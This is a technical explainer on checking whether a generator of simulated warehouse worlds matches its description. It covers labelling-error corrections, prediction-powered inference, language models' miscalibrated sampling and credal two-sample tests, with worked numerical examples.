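Recent benchmarks show which questions models are likely to get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them about images. The models answered wrongly in 2.2% to 31% of attempts. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause.

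Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found much higher error rates on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and none solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

Neither benchmark gives an error rate that a designer can use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models found too easy. A model will probably do much better on "Is there a person in this aisle?" than these figures suggest. The designer should expect more trouble with "Does the pallet block the aisle?", which is about position, and "How many pallets are there?", which is about counting.

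More reasoning may not help much with visual tasks, since it barely improved performance on them in tests by Kelly and colleagues. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, the share of families of four related questions that it got right on every attempt rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones.

A majority vote among several models relies on the models making different mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks and finds that the models often made the same mistakes. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. So the designer has to measure her labeller's errors on her own worlds.

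### Correcting for labelling errors

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no labeller. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the probability that it answers "yes" when the true answer is yes. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the probability that it answers "no" when the true answer is no. If the true share of worlds with a person is θ, the labeller will report a share of

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true share of 10% appears as 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. A true share of 20% appears as 22%. Solving for θ gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

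θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For an observed 13.5%, this returns 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%.

To test the claim of 20%, the designer should compare the labelled share with 22%. Labelling errors shrink the gap she is looking for from 10 points to 8.5, so she needs about 167 worlds instead of 108. If she compares the labelled share with 20% instead, a perfect generator will fail the test about 60% of the time with 2,000 worlds.

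Labelling errors matter far more for rare features. Suppose 1% of worlds should have a collapsed shelf and the generator never makes one. With perfect labels, about 300 worlds without a collapse are enough to reject the claim. With this labeller, the designer has to distinguish a flag rate of 5.0% from one of 5.85%, which takes about 4,500 worlds. She can avoid needing most of these worlds by having a person check only the ones that the labeller flags. About 330 worlds would then be enough, with about 17 to check. The person removes the false alarms, so the only remaining error is the 10% of collapses that the labeller misses.

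The same check is essential for requirements. In 300 worlds with no blocked routes, a labeller with 95% specificity will wrongly report a blocked route in about 15.

### When the correction fails

The designer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from worlds that a person has also labelled, and errors in these estimates carry over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share as

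[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of worlds that only the labeller has seen, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled worlds whose true answers are "no" and "yes". When θ is small, the specificity term usually dominates, so most of the human labels should go to worlds without the feature. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and dividing the rest according to the error rates found.

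Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a sounder use, correcting a model's judgements of whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers labelled 164 pairs by hand and found a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. They computed the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers and redrawing both error rates.

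The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the denominator is small or differs between the sources being compared. One language model graded the answers of two others. The denominator was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on only one model's answers can reverse a comparison, and in one case the corrected result confidently favoured the worse model.

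The equivalent mistake for worlds is to measure the labeller's accuracy on one generator and reuse the result for another. Suppose the second generator's worlds are darker, and the labeller's sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. A correct share of 20% then appears as 18%, and the old correction turns this into 15.3%, so the designer would blame the generator for a labelling error.

### Prediction-powered inference

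In *prediction-powered inference*, the designer has a person label a random subset of the generated worlds, measures the average error of the automatic labels in that subset, and subtracts it from the automatic result for the rest. This does not require estimating sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the labeller marks 13.5% of 1,000 worlds as containing a person. In another 200 worlds from the same generator, it marks 27 and the human marks 20. The labeller's share is too high by 7/200, or 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%. A poor labeller makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

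A tuned version gives the automatic labels only as much weight as they deserve:

estimate = human share + λ × (automatic share in the large set − automatic share in the human-labelled set).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the automatic labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best λ and compare the variances. For the example, where the best λ is about 0.55, their formulas give these margins of error.

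| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no automatic labels | ±4.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±3.0 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. With 200 human labels, the tuned method is about as precise as 370 human labels would be on their own. Its interval, from 7% to 13%, excludes the stated 20%.

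Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the basic method has a smaller variance than the correction unless the labeller is perfect. The difference can be large when the labeller is poor. They used language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons. The correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide.

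Lee and colleagues defend the correction for cases where the human-labelled examples come from a different distribution than the rest. For example, a designer might want to reuse labels from an older generator that made more people. Prediction-powered inference can then be biased, while the correction stays valid as long as the labeller's errors depend only on whether a person is present. Fiedler's biology results are a reason to be cautious about that condition. Labelling 200 fresh worlds from each new generator is worth the effort to avoid a wrong verdict, and with fresh labels the tuned method is the better choice.

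### When the target frequencies are uncertain

So far the designer has treated "one world in five" as exact or replaced it with a fixed range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) treat the target frequencies as unknown in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to know how well a suite of driving scenarios represents the conditions a vehicle will meet.

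Their method is Bayesian, so it combines a prior belief with observations.

1. Divide the possible conditions into K categories.
2. State the expected share y_k of each category, and a strength n₀, which is the number of observations that this belief is worth.
3. Collect n real observations, of which c_k fall in category k. The updated estimate of the category's share is (n₀y_k + c_k) / (n₀ + n).
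4. Repeat the calculation over a range of strengths, and over a range of expected shares if the experts disagree. The result is a *credal set*, here a convex set of possible target distributions.
5. Compute the total variation distance between the suite and these distributions, and report the lowest and highest values.

The expected shares can come from traffic surveys, weather records or experts. An expert may say, for example, that most operations occur on highways during the daytime. The method turns such statements into probabilities, or into upper and lower bounds if the expert can only give a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer no rule for this conversion, and the designer still has to approve the numbers.

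One example has five two-valued factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which make 2⁵ = 32 categories. The expected shares include dependencies, such as more bad weather on urban roads than on highways. The suite has 1,600 artificial scenarios and deliberately includes more difficult ones than the expected shares would give. It gives extra weight to bad weather (1.4 times), urban roads (1.3), night (1.25), heavy traffic (1.2) and low speed (1.15).

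| Strength of the prior belief | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.0045 |

The reported interval is therefore 0.00114 to 0.00452, and the researchers conclude that the suite is highly representative.

That conclusion does not follow. The distance is almost exactly proportional to the strength of the belief, so it would be zero if the belief had no weight. This happens only if the observations have the same distribution as the suite. The suite's own counts were probably used as the observations, which would make any suite appear to match. The distance between the suite and the expected shares, calculated directly from the published frequencies and weights, is about 0.11, more than 20 times the top of the interval.

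The method is more informative with separate observations. Suppose the warehouse designer expects a person in 20% of worlds and gives this belief a strength equivalent to between 5 and 20 observations. She then visits 30 real warehouses and finds a person in the aisle in three. The updated share is (5 × 0.2 + 3) / 35 = 11.4% at the lower strength and 14% at the higher. If the generator's share is 10%, its distance from the updated share is between 0.014 and 0.04.

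This interval covers her uncertainty about how much to trust the prior belief, but not the sampling error in 30 visits. Three in 30 is compatible with a true share from 2% to 27%. The lower limit can also be too high, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compute both limits at the ends of the range of strengths, and the smallest distance can occur at a strength between them. If the generator's share were 12%, the distances at the two ends would be 0.006 and 0.02, but the distance at a strength of 7.5 would be zero.

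With no real observations, the strength has no effect, because the updated share equals the expected one. The distance for a generator at 10% is then 0.10 at every strength. This looks precise only because the designer has entered a single number. If she allows for a true share anywhere from 15% to 25%, the distance ranges from 0.05 to 0.15.

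## Making reference samples from a description, and testing against several at once

The designer can also collect a few hundred worlds that fit her description instead of turning it into claims. She then uses these worlds as the reference sample in an ordinary two-sample test, which lets her compare features she never thought to list. But the test compares the generator with the distribution those worlds come from, which may not be the one she intended.

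### Where the worlds come from

She might ask people who run warehouses to write the worlds. Each expert's worlds then reflect the warehouses that come to mind when they read the description. They draw on real knowledge, such as where people leave pallets, but may include too many memorable cases. If the description asks for a person in one world in five and an expert puts one in exactly 40 of 200 worlds, the sample adds no information about how often people should appear. Worlds by the same expert also tend to resemble each other. If five experts write 40 worlds each and the correlation within an expert's worlds is only 0.1, the 200 worlds count as about 41 independent ones.

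She might instead select real cases that fit the description. Her sample then depends on which cases were recorded and which of those she picked. Suppose a person is in the aisle 20% of the time, and the warehouse's cameras save every clip with a person but only a quarter of the others. People then appear in 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 50% of the saved clips. If she knows the saving rule, she can correct for it by counting each clip of an empty aisle four times, but she can't correct for a rule she doesn't know, such as a habit she hasn't noticed of skipping warehouses that look odd.

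The easiest option is to have a language model or a second generator produce the worlds. They then come from that model's output distribution for her prompt. There is strong evidence that models often don't produce events at the rate a prompt specifies.

### Language models as samplers

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this failure *probabilistic miscalibration*. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly repeat that figure, but the probabilities it uses to pick its next word do not match the figure. The paper also gives examples without a stated rate. GPT-4o, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct chose the name Avery 40 times more often than its frequency in the US population would suggest.

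Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. In 200 separate calls, they asked GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it picked A every time. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for the model's samples and 0.03 for its descriptions. Those prompts contained the answer, so describing it required little more than copying. In a harder test, the model had to reproduce Americans' answers to 100 survey questions without being told the results. The average distance was 0.22 when the model estimated the share of people giving each answer, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people.

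If a model treated "one world in five has a person" as GPT-4o treated the 70/30 instruction, no reference world would contain a person. The test would then reject a generator that follows the description and pass one that never produces people.

Other models have this problem too. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by requesting 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When each sample came from a separate call, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. The paper also tested six models on a task close to writing worlds from a description. They had to describe a person in a coat many times, matching stated shares for gender and ethnicity, and they systematically missed those shares.

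The order of the options can matter too. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". The models favoured "up", but when the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right". A designer who reordered the shifts in her description might therefore get a different mix of day, evening and night worlds.

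Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, does not solve this. Jang and colleagues calculate that some of their targets would need a temperature near 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Asking for all the samples in one response helps a little: in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the median model passed 7% of the distributions this way and the best passed 40%. But samples from one response depend on each other. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier numbers, its choices were close to uniform overall, but it tended to avoid recent values. A designer who asks for 20 worlds per response should therefore shuffle whole responses in a permutation test.

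Much of the failure seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, although the raw models were also unreliable samplers. In the OLMo 2 family, Jang and colleagues found an average distance of 0.24 before this training and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three successive stages.

### Training models to sample better

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution. One version trained each model on many numbers drawn from that distribution, and the other trained it on the correct probability of every possible next token. The researchers then tested the models on 12 kinds of distribution left out of the training.

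Both versions reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, measured by Wasserstein distance (the average distance the samples would have to move to match the target). Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When the researchers repeatedly asked Qwen3-14B for things like a random city, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to as much as 49%. This share rose for eight of the 12 models and fell for the three weakest cases, Qwen3-0.6B and two small Llama models. The models often got worse at arithmetic.

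Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use the MMD witness function as a training signal. The model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer x earns a reward of

2 × [q(x) − p̂(x)],

where q(x) is the target probability of x and p̂(x) is its share among the other answers. An answer that comes up too often gets a negative reward, so the model learns to give it less often.

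Their results show that a model can badly misjudge rare events. They told a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times the stated rate. If a reference sample had a collapsed shelf in 4.1% of worlds instead of the intended 0.5%, a test with about 270 worlds per sample would have an 80% chance of rejecting a generator with exactly the right rate.

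### Drawing the frequencies outside the model

The designer should use a random number generator for every frequency she can write down, because it is exact and takes little compute. She can draw the shift, the light and whether there is a person, then ask the language model for a world with those features and check that the world contains them. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can also convert a random number in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution, although this can fail when the conversion is complicated.

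If the description doesn't give a frequency, she can ask the model to estimate it and then draw from the estimate herself. The survey experiment suggests that this works better than letting the model sample, but a distance of 0.22 is still large.

This method guarantees only the frequencies she draws, which she could have tested on the generated worlds alone, with fewer worlds and no reference sample. The reference sample adds a comparison of everything else, such as the clutter on the floor or the layout of the shelves, but in those features it reflects the habits of whoever or whatever wrote it. Worlds from experts or real warehouses are therefore much more useful for that comparison than worlds from a language model.

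### When the generator and the reference share a bias

Let R be the distribution the reference sample comes from. By the triangle inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, R) + TV(R, Q).

A two-sample test gives evidence only about the last term. Suppose the designer uses the same language model to write the generator's worlds and the reference worlds, and it puts a person in 10% of both. Then R = Q, and the test can't detect that the share should be 20%, however many worlds it uses. Passing the test may show only that the two sources have the same bias.

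Using models from two companies does not rule this out. When Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. Gu and colleagues report that Qwen3, with its reasoning turned off, always returned 42. The total variation distance between those two sets of answers is 0.22, but GPT-4o is at least 0.77 from the uniform distribution and Qwen3 is 0.99 from it. With ten answers from each, a test would detect a difference between the two models only about 5% of the time, but it would almost always distinguish either one from a real random number generator.

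Shared training data can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Hu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models train on the narrow output of earlier models. A generator trained on a language model's worlds may therefore match that model's output for reasons unrelated to real warehouses. The designer should record which models and data went into each source, and include at least one source that does not depend on the models or data used to build the generator.

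### What disagreement between sources can show

Suppose the description says only that warehouses have "occasional pedestrians". Three experts each write a set of worlds from it, and put a person in 10%, 20% and 30% of their worlds, respectively.

The designer can first test the experts' worlds against each other. About 59 worlds from each expert are enough to distinguish 10% from 30% with 80% power, but distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 from each. She can then ask the experts why they differ. If the first was thinking of a night shift and the third of the weeks before Christmas, the description needs a sentence about when the robot will work. Once she adds it, the experts can write new worlds.

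Disagreement between reference samples can also expose a bias that one of them shares with the generator. If the experts' worlds resemble real recordings, and a language model's worlds resemble only the generator's, there is good reason to distrust the language model as a reference.

The experts may still disagree because nobody knows the right answer. She could pool their worlds, but that gives each expert a weight of one third. The pooled share is 20%, so a generator at 15% would fail the test given enough samples, even though 15% lies between the first two experts' shares. To avoid choosing the weights herself, she can test whether any set of weights would make the experts' worlds match the generator's.

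### The credal specification test

Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn this question into a test. If the experts' distributions are R₁, …, R_r, the credal set contains every mixture

η₁R₁ + … + η_rR_r,

with weights η that are not negative and add up to 1. The null hypothesis of the *specification test* is that Q is one of these mixtures. The alternative is that no choice of weights gives Q. With a single expert, this is the ordinary null hypothesis that Q = R₁.

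The test has four steps.

1. Randomly split each expert's worlds, and the generator's, into an estimation part and a test part.
2. On the estimation parts, find the weights that make the mixture as close as possible to the generator's worlds in MMD.
3. Build a sample from that mixture using the test parts. For each place in the sample, choose an expert at random according to the weights, then take one of that expert's unused worlds.
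4. Compare this sample with the generator's test worlds in an ordinary MMD permutation test.

For the second step, let M_ij be the average similarity between a world by expert i and one by expert j, and let m_j be the average similarity between a generated world and one by expert j. Up to a constant, the squared MMD is then

Σ Σ η_i η_j M_ij − 2 Σ η_j m_j.

This function is convex in the weights, so standard software can find the minimum reliably.

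The test treats each expert as a separate distribution, so it isn't a problem if all of one expert's worlds share a habit. But each expert's worlds still have to be independent draws from that expert's distribution.

### Why an even split causes false alarms

Using half the worlds for estimation and half for testing leaves an error that the permutation test does not account for. The estimated weights are never exactly right, so even when the null hypothesis is true, the sample in the third step comes from a slightly wrong mixture.

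More data does not help if the split stays the same. With n_e worlds for estimation, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_e. With n_t worlds for testing, the smallest difference that the test can notice shrinks at the same rate, as 1/√n_t. Chau and colleagues show that the resulting error in the test statistic is of order

√(n_t / n_e).

With an even split, this ratio is always 1. For the false alarm rate to approach 5%, n_t has to become small compared with n_e. They recommend n_t = n_e^(3/4). With 1,000 worlds from each source, that gives about 844 for estimation and 156 for the test.

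For a generator at 15% and the three experts above, a large-sample approximation gives a false alarm rate of about 13% with an even split, however many worlds the designer collects. With the recommended split, the rate is about 6.5% at 1,000 worlds per source and falls slowly towards 5% as she adds more.

### How the test performed

Chau and colleagues mainly tested the method on simulated data with three reference distributions, each a bell curve in ten dimensions. When the null hypothesis was true, the other sample came from a random mixture of the three. When the null hypothesis was false, that sample came from a mixture of distributions with the same centres but heavier tails. They repeated each experiment 500 times.

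The even split produced too many false alarms, and larger samples did not fix this. The recommended split produced slightly too many with small samples, but its rate settled at the 5% level as the samples grew. It also detected the heavier tails more often than two earlier methods, even though those methods used more of the data for testing. A designer who also had several versions of the generator could use a related test, which checks whether two credal sets overlap. With 3,000 draws from each source, that test's false alarm rate was 14% with an even split and 4% with a split that left fewer draws for testing than the recommended one.

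More references make the weights harder to estimate. With five or ten references instead of three, the excess of false alarms was larger and took more data to disappear. Chau and colleagues also tried a split slightly less even than half and half, with n_t = n_e^0.9. Its false alarm rate approaches 5% in theory, but showed no sign of doing so with 7,500 draws from each source.

They also considered using all the data for both estimation and testing. This usually made the test too cautious, but in the overlap test the false alarm rate rose as the samples grew.

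### Three experts and one attribute

If the designer records only whether there is a person in the aisle, every mixture of the three experts has a person there in between 10% and 30% of worlds. A generator at 15% matches both an even mixture of the first two experts and a mixture with three quarters of the weight on the first and one quarter on the third. Chau and colleagues report that the test remains valid when several sets of weights fit.

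A generator at 5% matches no mixture. The closest mixture puts all the weight on the first expert. With the matching kernel, the MMD² between that mixture and the generator is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The table gives the approximate chance of rejection with the recommended split.

| Generator's share | Closest mixture | 1,000 worlds per source | 3,700 worlds per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | First expert only, 10% | 39% | 80% |
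| 15% | Several, 15% | 7% | 6% |
| 35% | Third expert only, 30% | 15% | 35% |

No expert will write 3,700 warehouses, but the designer doesn't need this test for a single attribute. She can check separately whether the generator's share is below the lowest expert's or above the highest. Detecting a generator share of 5% then takes about 340 worlds each from the generator and the first expert. If the experts state their rates instead, she can treat 10% to 30% as an interval target, and about 180 generated worlds are enough. The credal test is more useful when worlds have many attributes and she can't reduce the disagreement to a range, but she will probably need a source that can produce worlds in bulk.

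### Mixtures that no expert would accept

The credal set can contain distributions that every expert would reject. Suppose one expert pictures a modern warehouse with mostly wide aisles and few people, and another pictures an old one with mostly narrow aisles and more people. Each thinks people are equally common in narrow and wide aisles.

| | Worlds with narrow aisles | Person, if narrow | Person, if wide |
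|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Even mixture of the two | 50% | 28% | 12% |
| A compromise | 50% | 20% | 20% |

In the even mixture, people are more than twice as common in narrow aisles, because most narrow aisles come from the second expert. A generator with this pattern satisfies the null hypothesis, although both experts would call it wrong. Both might accept the compromise in the last row, but no mixture produces it, so a generator that matched it would fail the test given enough worlds.

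A mixture makes sense if the robot will work in both kinds of warehouse and the designer doesn't know how often it will be in each. It makes less sense if the experts are describing the same warehouse and at least one is mistaken. The designer should decide which case applies before she runs the test.

### More disagreement makes passing easier

If a fourth expert puts a person in 60% of worlds, every share from 10% to 60% becomes acceptable. A new source can enlarge the credal set but never shrink it, so collecting more evidence can make the test more lenient. Chau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend judging the quality of each source, if necessary with a method for finding outlying distributions. A team that wants its generator approved could exploit this by adding an unusual reference. The designer should therefore choose the sources, like an equivalence margin, before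 she sees any generated worlds.

Passing the test also means only that it did not reject the null hypothesis. With 1,000 worlds from each source, the generator at 5% passes 61% of the time, partly because the recommended split leaves few worlds for testing. To show that the generator is close to some acceptable mixture, she would need an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. None of the four credal tests in the paper does this.
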